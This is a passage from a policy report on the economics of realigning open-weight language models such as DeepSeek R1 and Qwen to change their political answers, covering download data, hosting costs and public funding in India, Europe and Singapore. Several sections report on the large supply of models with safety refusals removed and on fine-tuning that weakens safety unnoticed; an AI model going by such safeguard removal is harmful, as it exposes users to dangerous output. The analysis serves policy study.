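Most of these governments are paying for better performance in their own languages, and many also want less dependence on foreign suppliers. Changing political values is a stated purpose of only some projects, such as Taiwan's TAIDE. The Index classifies projects by how they build and release their models, so it can't show how many governments have tested how the models they fund answer political questions. A local-language version can keep its base model's faults or acquire new ones, as the Ugandan chatbot did when it softened criticism of Uganda's government.

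Governments tend to release the models they build. Of the 50 projects, 37 have released weights, 26 of them under permissive licences, and six more have announced that they will release theirs. But most citizens can't run a model themselves and will use whatever a host or app offers.

### Processors and wages

The countries that most need a model in their own language often have the least money and the fewest engineers to make one. Downloads by developers' country give indirect evidence of this. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed downloads of 851,000 models of all kinds from Hugging Face. For models created between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads, American ones for 15.8%, British ones for 3.6% and Indian ones for 3.4%. The other leading countries were France, Germany, Singapore and Switzerland, each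 with 1% or less. No African or Latin American country was among the leaders.

Developers with no stated affiliation accounted for another 33.8% of downloads and could live anywhere, so the real distribution may be less lopsided.

Low wages offset some of the disadvantage, mostly in small projects. At wages of $60 an hour, the university budget worked out earlier comes to about $165,000 and the ministry's to about $2.6 million. If a country pays $10 an hour and rents processors at the same dollar prices, the university project costs about $42,000. The ministry's service still costs about $1.7 million, because computing makes up almost 90% of that bill. A poor country can therefore afford to make a realigned version much more easily than it can afford to offer that version to its citizens.

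Even the saving on wages depends on skilled people being available. Someone who can train a large model may be able to earn several times the local salary at a foreign company, and a ministry that has to match that pay loses most of the saving.

### Which base models people download

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which tracks about 1,500 models, puts Hugging Face downloads by March 2026 at 1.15 billion for the leading Chinese language models, 723 million for American ones and 163 million for European ones. Qwen accounts for 942 million, about four-fifths of the Chinese total. A year earlier, American models were ahead of Chinese ones, with 177 million downloads to 97 million.

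Developers have moved to Qwen too. In February 2026 it was the base for 69% of new derivatives on Hugging Face, up from 1% in January 2024. Llama's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and has since fallen to 11%. Most people who publish these derivatives are presumably trying to improve a model at some task, such as summarising medical notes. They have no interest in how it answers questions about Taiwan, but their versions may still give the same answers as the original.

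About three-quarters of the downloads are of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which are small enough to run on a laptop or a single graphics card. DeepSeek leads only among the largest models, where it has 47% of downloads. Its R1 model was the most downloaded model of more than 250 billion parameters, with 24.8 million downloads by 23 May 2026, but a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters had 206.8 million. Public argument about Chinese values in AI has centred on R1, even though small models are downloaded far more. Small models are cheap to realign, though steering also weakened their safety refusals.

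Download counts are a poor measure of use. Hugging Face counts any request for a model's files, including requests from software that fetches a small model thousands of times for automatic tests. A company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million customers adds only one download. The counts also leave out downloads from other sites, such as China's ModelScope. Lambert and Brand filtered out suspicious jumps in the older data but not in the newer data. Their totals are also inconsistent, since the three regional figures add up to 2.04 billion but elsewhere they put the total at over 3 billion.

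Longpre and colleagues counted more strictly. They allowed one download per user per day and, for their country shares, included only downloads within a year of a model's creation. By this count, China's lead over the United States was much smaller, at 17.1% to 15.8%. Their data also stop in August 2025 and include image generators, so the two studies are not directly comparable. China leads in both, but the 1.15 billion figure is not a count of users.

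Lambert and Brand also use data from OpenRouter, which counts the tokens that models process. Among its ten most used open models each month, Chinese models' share of tokens rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. Token counts are closer to real use, although Longpre and colleagues rejected OpenRouter as a source because its customers and models are unrepresentative. The data leave out companies that buy directly from DeepSeek or run Llama on their own machines.

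### Modified versions and repackagers

Making modified models has become much easier. 10a Labs counted 3,471 original models without safety refusals published between January 2024 and early March 2026. Producers published about 89 a month until November 2025, when a tool automated the work. The rate then rose to about 338 a month, and the number of producers grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

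Other people then copy these models into compressed formats that run on ordinary computers. 10a Labs found 8,164 such copies, an average of 2.4 for each original. Three accounts made 52% of the copies. Only 24% of the producers who modify models also repackage models, so the two groups are mostly different and nobody has to do both jobs.

More supply did not obviously lead to more use. 10a Labs also counted new applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use these models, and found that they rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. But the increase began in mid-2025, several months before the automated tool appeared, and coincided with improvements to Ollama, a program that downloads and starts a model with a single command. Of the 1,643 applications, 43% mention Ollama in their instructions and 14% mention a direct download from Hugging Face.

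The timing doesn't prove that easy installation caused the growth, since people were building more AI applications of every kind in 2025. But data on ordinary models also show that convenience matters. Many people who use a Chinese model never download anything from the company that made it. Longpre and colleagues found that a group that repackages models for the desktop program LM Studio accounted for 16.4% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek's own account and 4.6% for Qwen's.

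Someone who wants a realigned version to spread should therefore publish it in the compressed formats these programs use, or persuade a repackager to do so. They should also test each format, because quantisation can bring refusals back.

### What happened to the realigned versions of R1

R1 is unusually good for comparison because two well-known companies published realigned versions with free weights within three months of its release. The next table gives monthly downloads from Hugging Face. The 2025 figures come from pages kept by DeepSeek, Perplexity and Microsoft. The 2026 figures come from *Models*, a list kept by the Hugging Face user MD-J1, and from a copy of Microsoft's notes on its model, *MAI DS R1*.

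| Model | Late 2025 | August–September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R1 | 1,210,000 | 777,000 |
| R1 1776 | 73,000 | – |
| MAI-DS-R1 | 284 | 526 |
| R1, 70-billion-parameter version | 345,000 | – |
| R1 1776, 70-billion-parameter version | 1,830 | – |

In late 2025 people downloaded R1 about 17 times as often as Perplexity's R1 1776 and more than 4,000 times as often as Microsoft's MAI-DS-R1. In Microsoft's own tests, MAI-DS-R1 did better than R1 1776 on safety and at least as well on political questions, so lower quality does not explain why it attracted so few users. R1 1776 came out two months earlier and received much more attention.

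The larger download counts can't all represent complete copies. R1 1776 takes up about 1,340 gigabytes, so 73,000 full downloads would total about 98 petabytes in one month. Many of the requests probably came from software that was only checking the files. Monthly counts also vary for reasons unrelated to use, so the ratios are rough, but counting problems alone can't explain a ratio of thousands to one.

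Hosts also lost interest. According to OpenRouter's *Microsoft AI* (2025), no provider has served MAI-DS-R1 since 12 December 2025. In November 2026, OpenRouter listed R1 1776 without a price, which suggests that nobody was serving it either. These pages cover only hosts that work with OpenRouter, and Microsoft's catalogue page *MAI-DS-R1* still offered that model in March 2026.

The original R1 was ageing too, but customers were still using it through OpenRouter in January 2026, when it processed 32.8 million prompt tokens a day (OpenRouter's *DeepSeek* (2025)). By then DeepSeek had replaced it with better models. The first, an update of R1, arrived on 28 May 2025, about six weeks after Microsoft released MAI-DS-R1. The update had 476,000 downloads a month in late 2025, and OpenRouter still listed a price for it in November 2026 (OpenRouter's *DeepSeek*). After May 2025, anyone who wanted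 Microsoft's political corrections had to accept an older model.

### Why the unmodified versions spread

The evidence suggests that training cost is not the main obstacle to the spread of realigned models. Hobbyists publish hundreds of modified models a month, and use of models without safety refusals was already rising before automation made them cheaper to produce. Training cost also can't explain why people chose R1 over R1 1776, since Perplexity and Microsoft had already paid to retrain R1 and given the results away. It can still stop a country that needs continued pretraining in a neglected language.

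Hosting costs explain more, because the cost per message depends on how many people share a model. If each message to R1 on OpenRouter contained 1,000 prompt tokens, the model received about 33,000 messages a day in January 2026. A realigned version with 6% of that traffic, roughly R1 1776's download share, would have received about 2,000. Renting eight B200 processors for it around the clock at Together AI's late-2026 price would have cost about 90 cents per message. R1's customers were paying about a fifth of a cent, assuming 500-token answers.

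The first customers to switch would therefore pay hundreds of times more, and hosts can stop offering a realigned version even if some people prefer it.

Hosting costs can't explain the difference in downloads between the smaller versions. DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter R1 and Perplexity's realigned version of it need the same hardware and are both free, yet people downloaded DeepSeek's about 190 times as often. Others had also repackaged R1 1776, and Perplexity's page for the full-size model listed 12 quantised versions and 11 further fine-tunes. Most people who could have had a realigned model at no extra cost either didn't know about it or didn't want it.

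This is roughly what we would expect from ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026), which points out that DeepSeek and others have succeeded abroad. When the Chinese company Baidu launched its chatbot Ernie Bot in 2023, many observers thought censorship would keep Chinese models from competing there.

Wide adoption shows that censorship doesn't drive most users away, but they may still care about it. A programmer who uses Qwen to write code may never see a political answer. Another user may not notice that an answer about Xinjiang has been reframed. Neither has knowingly accepted the censorship, unlike a user who notices it but decides that a cheaper or more capable model is worth it.

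The demand for models without safety refusals suggests people look for a changed version when the original stops them from doing what they want. Reframing is harder to notice than refusal, so if Chinese models continue to refuse less and reframe more, demand for realigned versions could fall even as the need for them grows.

A trial could distinguish between these explanations. A host could offer the original and a realigned version of a current model at the same price, describe the difference plainly, and record which one customers choose. It could then make the realigned version the default for half of new customers and the original the default for the rest, and count how many in each group switch. If almost nobody in either group switched, defaults would matter far more than preferences.

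Current evidence suggests that weak demand is the main cause, and that hosting costs and the speed at which base models go out of date make the problem worse. Training costs seem to be the smallest factor, at least for fine-tuned versions.

### The supply of base models

All of this depends on companies continuing to publish weights, which became less certain in 2026. In October, China proposed export controls that could restrict the release of its open models. Thorbecke, a columnist, argues in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing is making clear it could cut off the supply, but isn't doing so now. She expects that a cut-off would hurt foreign start-ups and research institutions more than it would hurt China's own AI industry. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* treats the possibility as a problem for countries that want AI of their own.

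The proposal fits Xi Jinping's remarks at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. He called for encouraging open source, and some observers took this as a promise that open releases would continue. Webster notes that Xi then spoke about risk and keeping AI controllable. The Chinese government has long demanded both development and security, and Webster thinks it hasn't yet decided how to balance them for open-weight models.

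The companies have their own reasons to publish less. Alibaba has signalled a more closed approach to Qwen, which would affect more derivatives than the same decision by any other company. In spring 2026 Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said the company's new model, Muse Spark, was not suitable for open release "in its current form". Internal reviews had found that, before safeguards were applied, its chemical and biological capabilities crossed Meta's "high risk" threshold. The decision seems to have been temporary, since hosts were listing an open version of Muse Spark by November. A company's refusal to publish one model is therefore weak evidence of what it will publish six months later.

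The United States is also trying to reduce the use of Chinese models without banning them outright. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, describes bans on government purchases, technical measures against copying American models, and support for American open-weight ones. By October 2026 the government had not put Chinese model developers on its trade blacklist. Williams (2026), in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that America's strategy of focusing on the most advanced models may be losing ground to cheaper open ones.

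A ban on buying Chinese models could create the paying customers that realigned versions have lacked, but only if it doesn't cover derivatives. If it covers every model descended from a Chinese one, an agency can't comply by buying a realigned Qwen, however well someone has corrected it.

American alternatives exist, but few people had built on them by early 2026. Models from NVIDIA, the Allen Institute for AI and IBM had about 54 million downloads together between August 2025 and March 2026. OpenAI's open models did much better, and its 120-billion-parameter model alone had 37.8 million downloads by 23 May 2026, six times as many as any other model of similar size. AI Singapore has shown that a project can move between Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Nemotron, so a national project could continue after losing one supplier, though the loss would be expensive.

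Export controls also can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. If China stopped new releases, existing Qwen and DeepSeek models would keep working, and so would the adapters made for them. Realigners might save money for a while because they would have no newer Chinese base model to move to. But their models would gradually fall behind, and users would switch to more capable models with values chosen by the developers.

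## What public provision could change

A government could pay for realigned versions of open-weight models that companies and hobbyists don't supply. Whether it should do so depends on an argument about public goods, which part of the cost it would cover, and how much people trust it to choose a model's values.

### The public-good argument

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less of it for others and the producer can't easily charge for it. Applied to realignment, the argument has four steps:

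- Making a realigned version costs the same whether ten people use it or ten million.
- Its maker captures only a little of the benefit.
- Private makers therefore produce fewer versions than would be worth their cost.
- The shortage is worst in small languages.

Anyone can copy a realigned model's weights at almost no cost, but running the model costs money. Hosting costs a lot to set up, and then little per extra user until the servers reach capacity. A single realigned version also can't serve everyone, because people disagree about what a corrected answer should contain.

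It is also mostly true that a model's maker can't capture all the benefit the model creates. Once the weights are public, a rival host that paid nothing for the training can offer the same model for less. The maker can keep the weights private, but then fewer people benefit and outsiders can't inspect the model. Some of the benefit also goes to people who never use the model, such as pupils whose teacher used it to prepare a history lesson.

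Open-source software offers only a rough comparison. *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*, by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, cites a European Commission study which found that EU companies invested about €1 billion in open-source software in 2018, with an economic impact of €65–95 billion. That ratio is a poor guide to the value of realigned models, because most of that software saves its users money, and a realigned model's fuller answer about Xinjiang rarely does.

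The claim that private makers produce too few versions is harder to defend. Hobbyists already give modified models away, and CFG notes that thousands of versions without safeguards are free on Hugging Face, so a government has no reason to pay for more ablation. But hobbyists seldom have the money to hire people to check answers in Lao. Six in ten of those 10a Labs counted had published only one model, so users can't rely on them to redo the work for the next base model.

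The poor reception of R1 1776 is a bigger problem for the argument for public provision, because it suggests that few people want a corrected model even when it is free. In that case, there are too few corrected models only if more people would want one once they knew what the original leaves out. They might, because reframing is hard to notice, but nobody has measured this.

Suppose a version costs $30,000 per language to make and test, and its maker can collect $1 a year from one speaker in a hundred. The maker would collect $1 million a year from a language with 100 million speakers, but only $3,000 from one with 300,000. Speakers of the smaller language may need the version more, since less independent writing exists in their language, but they can't pay for it.

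### What each form of provision would save

A government can pay for training, for shared data and tests, for moving a version to new base models, or for hosting. It can also create customers through its own purchases, but this doesn't directly reduce the maker's costs. The next table shows what the first four options would have saved in the earlier budgets for a university group (about $165,000) and a ministry with a public chatbot (about $2.6 million).

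| What the government pays for | Saving for the university group | Saving for the ministry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing for training | $4,500 | $138,000 |
| Data, review and tests | $55,000 | $163,600 |
| Moving to new base models | $18,500 | about $100,000 |
| Hosting | $7,400 | $1,302,000 |

Free training would save the university group less than 3% of its bill and the ministry about 5%. Yet the largest public programmes mainly offer computing, on terms that suit training better than hosting.

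### Subsidised computing

India has the best-documented programme. Its cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a five-year budget of 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.25 billion at the time). Private companies bid to supply processors at a low hourly price, and the government pays part or all of the bill for approved users. The lowest bid for an H100 was around 140 rupees an hour, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). At 90 rupees to the dollar, that is about $1.55, well under half of what Together AI charges. The price of 65 rupees that officials often advertise applies to weaker processors, according to the website veda.ng.

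ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) reports that India's government had approved 237 projects and 9.3 million processor-hours by August 2026. About 2,500 runs like AI Singapore's continued pretraining of its smaller Nemotron model would use that many hours. The government had also chosen 20 proposals for new Indian models, and the start-up Sarvam had already released two, with 30 and 105 billion parameters.

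Most of the processors stood idle, though. According to veda.ng, which cites a press report, suppliers had committed 33,099 processors, the government had assigned 12,638 of them, and users were running 7,418, or 22% of the total. Telecomlive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) attributes this to slow deployment, slow allocation and users' lack of money. In October a senior official told Business Standard that there was still "not enough uptake". The government now plans to let suppliers sell capacity abroad and to buy five years of time on 10,000 new processors.

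The rules also favour new models over adapted ones. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* reports that the government pays the whole computing bill for training a foundation model but only 40% for work such as running a model. As a result, sixteen approvals for builders of foundation models accounted for 83% of the 12.75 billion rupees of committed subsidy, while researchers, students and fellows received 0.8%, according to an analysis by the news site ThePrint, quoted by Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*.

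A government would help realignment more by reversing these rates. A 40% subsidy on hosting would save the example ministry about $520,000, nearly four times its whole training bill. Short leases are another obstacle. *India's AI compute race* (Singh, 2026) quotes a consultant who complains that a seven-day limit on leases makes fine-tuning risky. Seven days is enough to train an adapter, which takes hours, and would have been enough even for AI Singapore's 114-hour run, but a public chatbot can't depend on such a short lease.

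Subsidised training may do little to displace foreign models. In November 2026 Sarvam began selling access to models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai alongside its own, which angered many Indians online (Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Sells Access To Chinese AI Models; Triggers Online Backlash* (2026)). The government denied that Sarvam had misused public support, and the company said the service ran on processors bought with private investment (Amar Ujala's *सर्वम एआई पर चीनी मॉडल का विवाद* (2026)). Hosting these models in India can keep customers' data in the country, but it doesn't change their answers.

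Europe's version is the AI Factories, which give companies and researchers access to public supercomputers and technical help. EU Reporter counts 19 in 16 countries and says the EU and participating countries have committed more than €2.6 billion to them and to smaller sites called Antennas. Their results are hard to judge. A 2026 call for proposals, listed by the advisory network Ideal-ist, asks applicants to develop common indicators of the programme's impact, which suggests that the factories lacked a common way to measure it. *From Frameworks to Factories* (Warso and Keseru, 2026), a study of EU spending, also devotes part of its analysis to the difficulty of working with the data.

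Europe's supercomputers typically allocate time for fixed periods of up to a year, which suits a research project but not a service with no planned end. The same is true of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource in the United States, which began as a pilot in January 2024 and gives researchers and teachers access to computing, data and models. A federal task force estimated in 2023 that the full version would cost $2.6 billion over six years.

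### Shared data, tests and adapters

India also has a public library of data and models called AIKosh. According to PIB, the government's press office, it held 7,541 datasets and 273 models in February 2026 and had recorded 26,000 downloads by the previous December. That is only about three downloads per item. The library gets about 200 crore rupees, or 2% of the IndiaAI budget, while computing gets more than 40%.

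In *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, Sahdev (2026) argues that the mission should spend more of its money on data. His test is whether something would happen without a subsidy, and he argues that computing gets cheaper anyway because large companies compete to supply it. Some rental and training prices rose in 2026, but his test still favours data in small languages, because competition among chip makers won't produce reviewed answers in Santali or a list of the facts that a good answer about Kashmir must contain.

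Value tests meet the same criterion even more clearly, because every maker and buyer can use one set of questions. CAISI, a US government body, came closest to providing this as a public service when it published measurements of Chinese models, but it largely stopped publishing them in 2026. Developers can train their models on a public test's questions, so the body that runs it should keep some questions secret and replace them regularly.

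Singapore comes closest to maintaining one set of adaptations across successive base models. It announced S$70 million in 2023 for the wider programme that includes SEA-LION, and the team has since moved between four model families. But Singapore pays for language ability, not changes in political stance. No public programme seems to maintain adapters for political values, even though one would cost far less.

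### Public hosting

Public AI is a nonprofit service that gives people free access to models made by public institutions. It opened in September 2025 with Switzerland's Apertus and also offered SEA-LION. Public AI says that in its first week it had more than 15,000 users and six hosting partners in five countries. Its *About the Inference Utility* (2025) explains that donated processor time and advertising subsidies make free access possible, and that the organisation hopes governments will provide lasting support.

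Public AI's *Behind the scenes* (2026) reports that the team planned to launch its service on three groups of eight A100 processors in Zurich, at a cost of about $124,000 in Amazon cloud credits over three months. That is about $2.40 per processor-hour, or roughly $500,000 a year. The team expected up to 2,500 simultaneous users. Demand grew faster than expected at launch, but the credits lasted much longer than planned, partly because the team moved some of the work to cheaper Intel hardware.

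After the credits ended, Public AI ran models of about 8 billion parameters, the size that most national projects produce, on ordinary processors instead of graphics cards. It has hosted the smaller Apertus model, Spain's ALIA models and EuroLLM this way. This could be the most useful lesson for a poor country, because a small model that answers political questions well may cost very little to offer.

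The early work also took a lot of engineering. The team had to build a login system, abuse filters and limits on each user's requests, and the cloud company's engineers helped solve many of the problems. AWS, the Amazon business that supplied the credits, describes Public AI as having "lean engineering resources". AWS has an interest in promoting its services, but Public AI also describes its team as fairly new to hosting and reliant on outside help.

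A public host can also realign a model without training it. Public AI has national system prompts for Switzerland and Singapore, and an experimental feature that gives the model access to national collections of documents. Both reach everyone who uses the host.

Public AI argues that national supercomputing centres aren't equipped to run a public service day and night. According to EPFL's *Apertus 1.5*, Switzerland's centre is now launching an online service for the new version of the model. The service is open to the centre's users, in effect Swiss academics, so ordinary citizens still need another host.

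### Procurement

Public purchases could give a realigned model the steady traffic it usually lacks. A server with eight B200s matches the commercial price per message at about 500,000 messages a day. Ten public bodies that each send 50,000 messages a day could share one, so no single body would have to pay for an idle server.

EU governments and public bodies buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year. CFG suggests they prefer an AI product with a published safety evaluation to an equally capable one without. A buyer could apply the same rule to values by asking sellers to publish their results on a common set of political questions or to offer a version that an outside body has tested. CFG opposes a general requirement to buy open models because it could force a ministry to accept a much worse product, whereas a preference between products of similar quality would not.

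The United States has already tried to influence the values of AI models through procurement. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". Sellers can meet part of the requirement by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications or evaluations, and such disclosures would help any buyer. But the order also describes diversity, equity and inclusion as a destructive ideology, so the government is taking a side on a disputed subject while requiring models to be neutral.

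Small countries could pool their purchases. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from a June 2026 workshop, discusses an open-model alternative to American and Chinese AI, which would work only if a group of countries agreed on standards and bought together. The memo warns that each country would be tempted to leave the hard work to the others, and that the US government might offer separate deals to break up the group. A shared set of test questions needs much less agreement, because each country can add its own questions and ignore those it dislikes.

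### A budget for twenty languages

Suppose a public body maintains adapters in 20 languages for three base models. At $1,200 each, a round of 60 adapters costs $72,000. That price covers one pass through 40,000 examples for Kimi K2.6 at Together AI, or about 16 passes through a smaller set of 2,400. Hosting the three models on dedicated servers with eight B200s each costs:

3 × 8 × $9.29 × 8,760 hours = about $1.95 million a year

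With two rounds of adapters a year, the full budget might look like this, again at $60 an hour for labour:

| Item | Assumption | First year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewed examples | 2,400 per language, 10 minutes each | $480,000 |
| Test questions | 300, translated into 20 languages | $34,500 |
| Adapters | two rounds of 60 | $144,000 |
| Checks on the new versions | 50 hours per language in each round | $120,000 |
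| Hosting | three servers, day and night | $1,953,000 |
| Permanent staff | six people | $720,000 |
| Total | | about $3.45 million |

Four ministries working separately, each covering five of these languages, would spend about $10.4 million, so sharing saves two-thirds. India has 22 officially listed languages, and the whole budget is less than 3% of the computing subsidy the country has already committed.

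Training the adapters is only 4% of the total, so a government that subsidised only that would hardly change who can offer a realigned model. Hosting is 57%, or almost $2 million a year, and its value depends entirely on how much people use the models. If each language brought 10,000 messages a day, hosting would cost 2.7 cents a message, compared with about a third of a cent for the original models on a shared service. It would be wiser to start with one server, which saves $1.3 million, and add the others when traffic requires them.

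The test questions, at $34,500, probably offer the best value, because a school or newspaper can use them to choose among existing models even if every adapter fails. The reviewed examples come second. No company is likely to pay for them in a small language, and makers can reuse them each time a new base model appears. Public hosting does the most for ordinary users, but it should wait until there is evidence of demand or public bodies commit to using it.

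### Governments as authors of values

A government that pays to remove another state's propaganda may replace it with its own. The Ugandan chatbot that went easier on its own country's government shows the risk.

Defenders of public provision can rightly reply that no option is free of politics, since a company or another government chose the original model's values. But that isn't a reason to trust whoever realigns the model. A foreign government's falsehoods about Taiwan may matter less to a Ugandan voter than a falsehood from their own government about a Ugandan election.

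Public hosting carries the most risk and has the most effect, because a host decides what its users see by default. If schools and offices have to use it, a false answer reaches almost everyone. A published set of questions is less dangerous because anyone can ignore or rewrite it. Where a government already controls the broadcasters, outside funders would do better to pay independent universities for tests and data than to pay the state for a chatbot.

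Democracies have a milder version of the problem, because officials and majorities would choose the values for everyone. Public AI invites people to decide "as a community" what a national system prompt should contain, but a vote leaves the losing side with a prompt it rejected. Languages also don't match political communities. Tamil speakers in India, Sri Lanka and Singapore may want different accounts of Sri Lanka's civil war, so one Tamil adapter can't suit them all.

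Competing versions would help. The computing for a second adapter for every language and base model would add $72,000 a round, and reviewers would add another $480,000, while hosting costs would barely change. Independent groups with different politics could each receive a grant to produce a version, as some countries fund rival newspapers or broadcasters. The host should then let users choose between the versions and explain how they differ, though most people will probably keep the default.

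Another safeguard is for the public body to publish its training examples along with its tests, so that opponents can see exactly what it taught the model. Funders would have to require this. IndiaAI lets the companies it supports keep the intellectual property in their models, and *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* counts three government-backed projects that are clearly closed. One of these, Oman's Moein, is for internal government use, so the public can't test it.

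Auditors should be independent of the body they examine. CFG recommends that government safety institutes commission evaluations from outside firms and publish their methods. But a government can stop commissioning an audit when its priorities change, as the end of CAISI's political tests shows. Funding more than one auditor for several years would make that harder. Auditors should also include questions about the sponsoring government's own record, which its officials are the least likely to suggest.

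Independent selection of a model isn't enough if the criteria don't cover how it answers political questions. Current AI, an international public-interest partnership, chose Apertus for its new chatbot after an outside evaluation of open-weight models. EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot* lists the criteria as provenance, openness, governance and multilingual ability. A model could do well on all four and still give a slanted account of a war.

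### Safeguards, speed and new public models

Teaching people to change a model's values also teaches them skills they could use to remove its safeguards. A public programme would probably add little danger, since CFG describes removing safeguards as requiring minimal expertise or cost. Accidental damage is a more realistic worry. CFG cites research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety by fine-tuning it and standard tests failed to detect the change. An official adapter might reach far more people than a hobbyist's, so the public body should test each adapter on harmful requests in every language before release and withdraw any version that does worse than its base model.

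Governments may also be too slow to keep up with new base models, which appear several times a year. By 9 February 2026, almost two years after the cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, its managers had received 401 crore rupees, or 3.9% of the five-year budget, according to veda.ng. Stanford FSI finds that national AI projects in many countries lack clear funding and expertise.

An agency that names a base model in a three-year contract will end up maintaining an old model. It could instead pay a permanent team to keep the examples and tests current, and let the team choose the base models. AI Singapore has worked roughly like this. Two rounds of realignment a year would keep the team's versions less than about six months behind, so it doesn't need to follow every release.

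Finally, the money might achieve more if spent on new public models. Their makers can publish all the training data, and the country would no longer depend on a foreign company to keep releasing weights. Openness alone doesn't put a model under public control. Schneier on Security's *Rewiring Democracy Now* points out that the Allen Institute's OLMo models are very open, but that the institute relies on Google and NVIDIA for computing and isn't under public control.

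Training the larger Apertus cost an estimated $22 million, which would pay for more than six years of the twenty-language programme. Apertus also needed a host once it was finished, and a new model trained on the usual web text tends to inherit the opinions in that text. Adapters are the better purchase if the only goal is to change a model's political answers.

But the two kinds of spending can support each other. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* notes that countries add to the supply of base models for everyone else when they train from scratch and publish the weights. The Swiss team has continued to improve its model and, according to EPFL, has released 16 compact versions for cheaper hardware. A country that can't afford to train its own model could adapt one of those, and would have an alternative if Alibaba or Meta stopped publishing weights.
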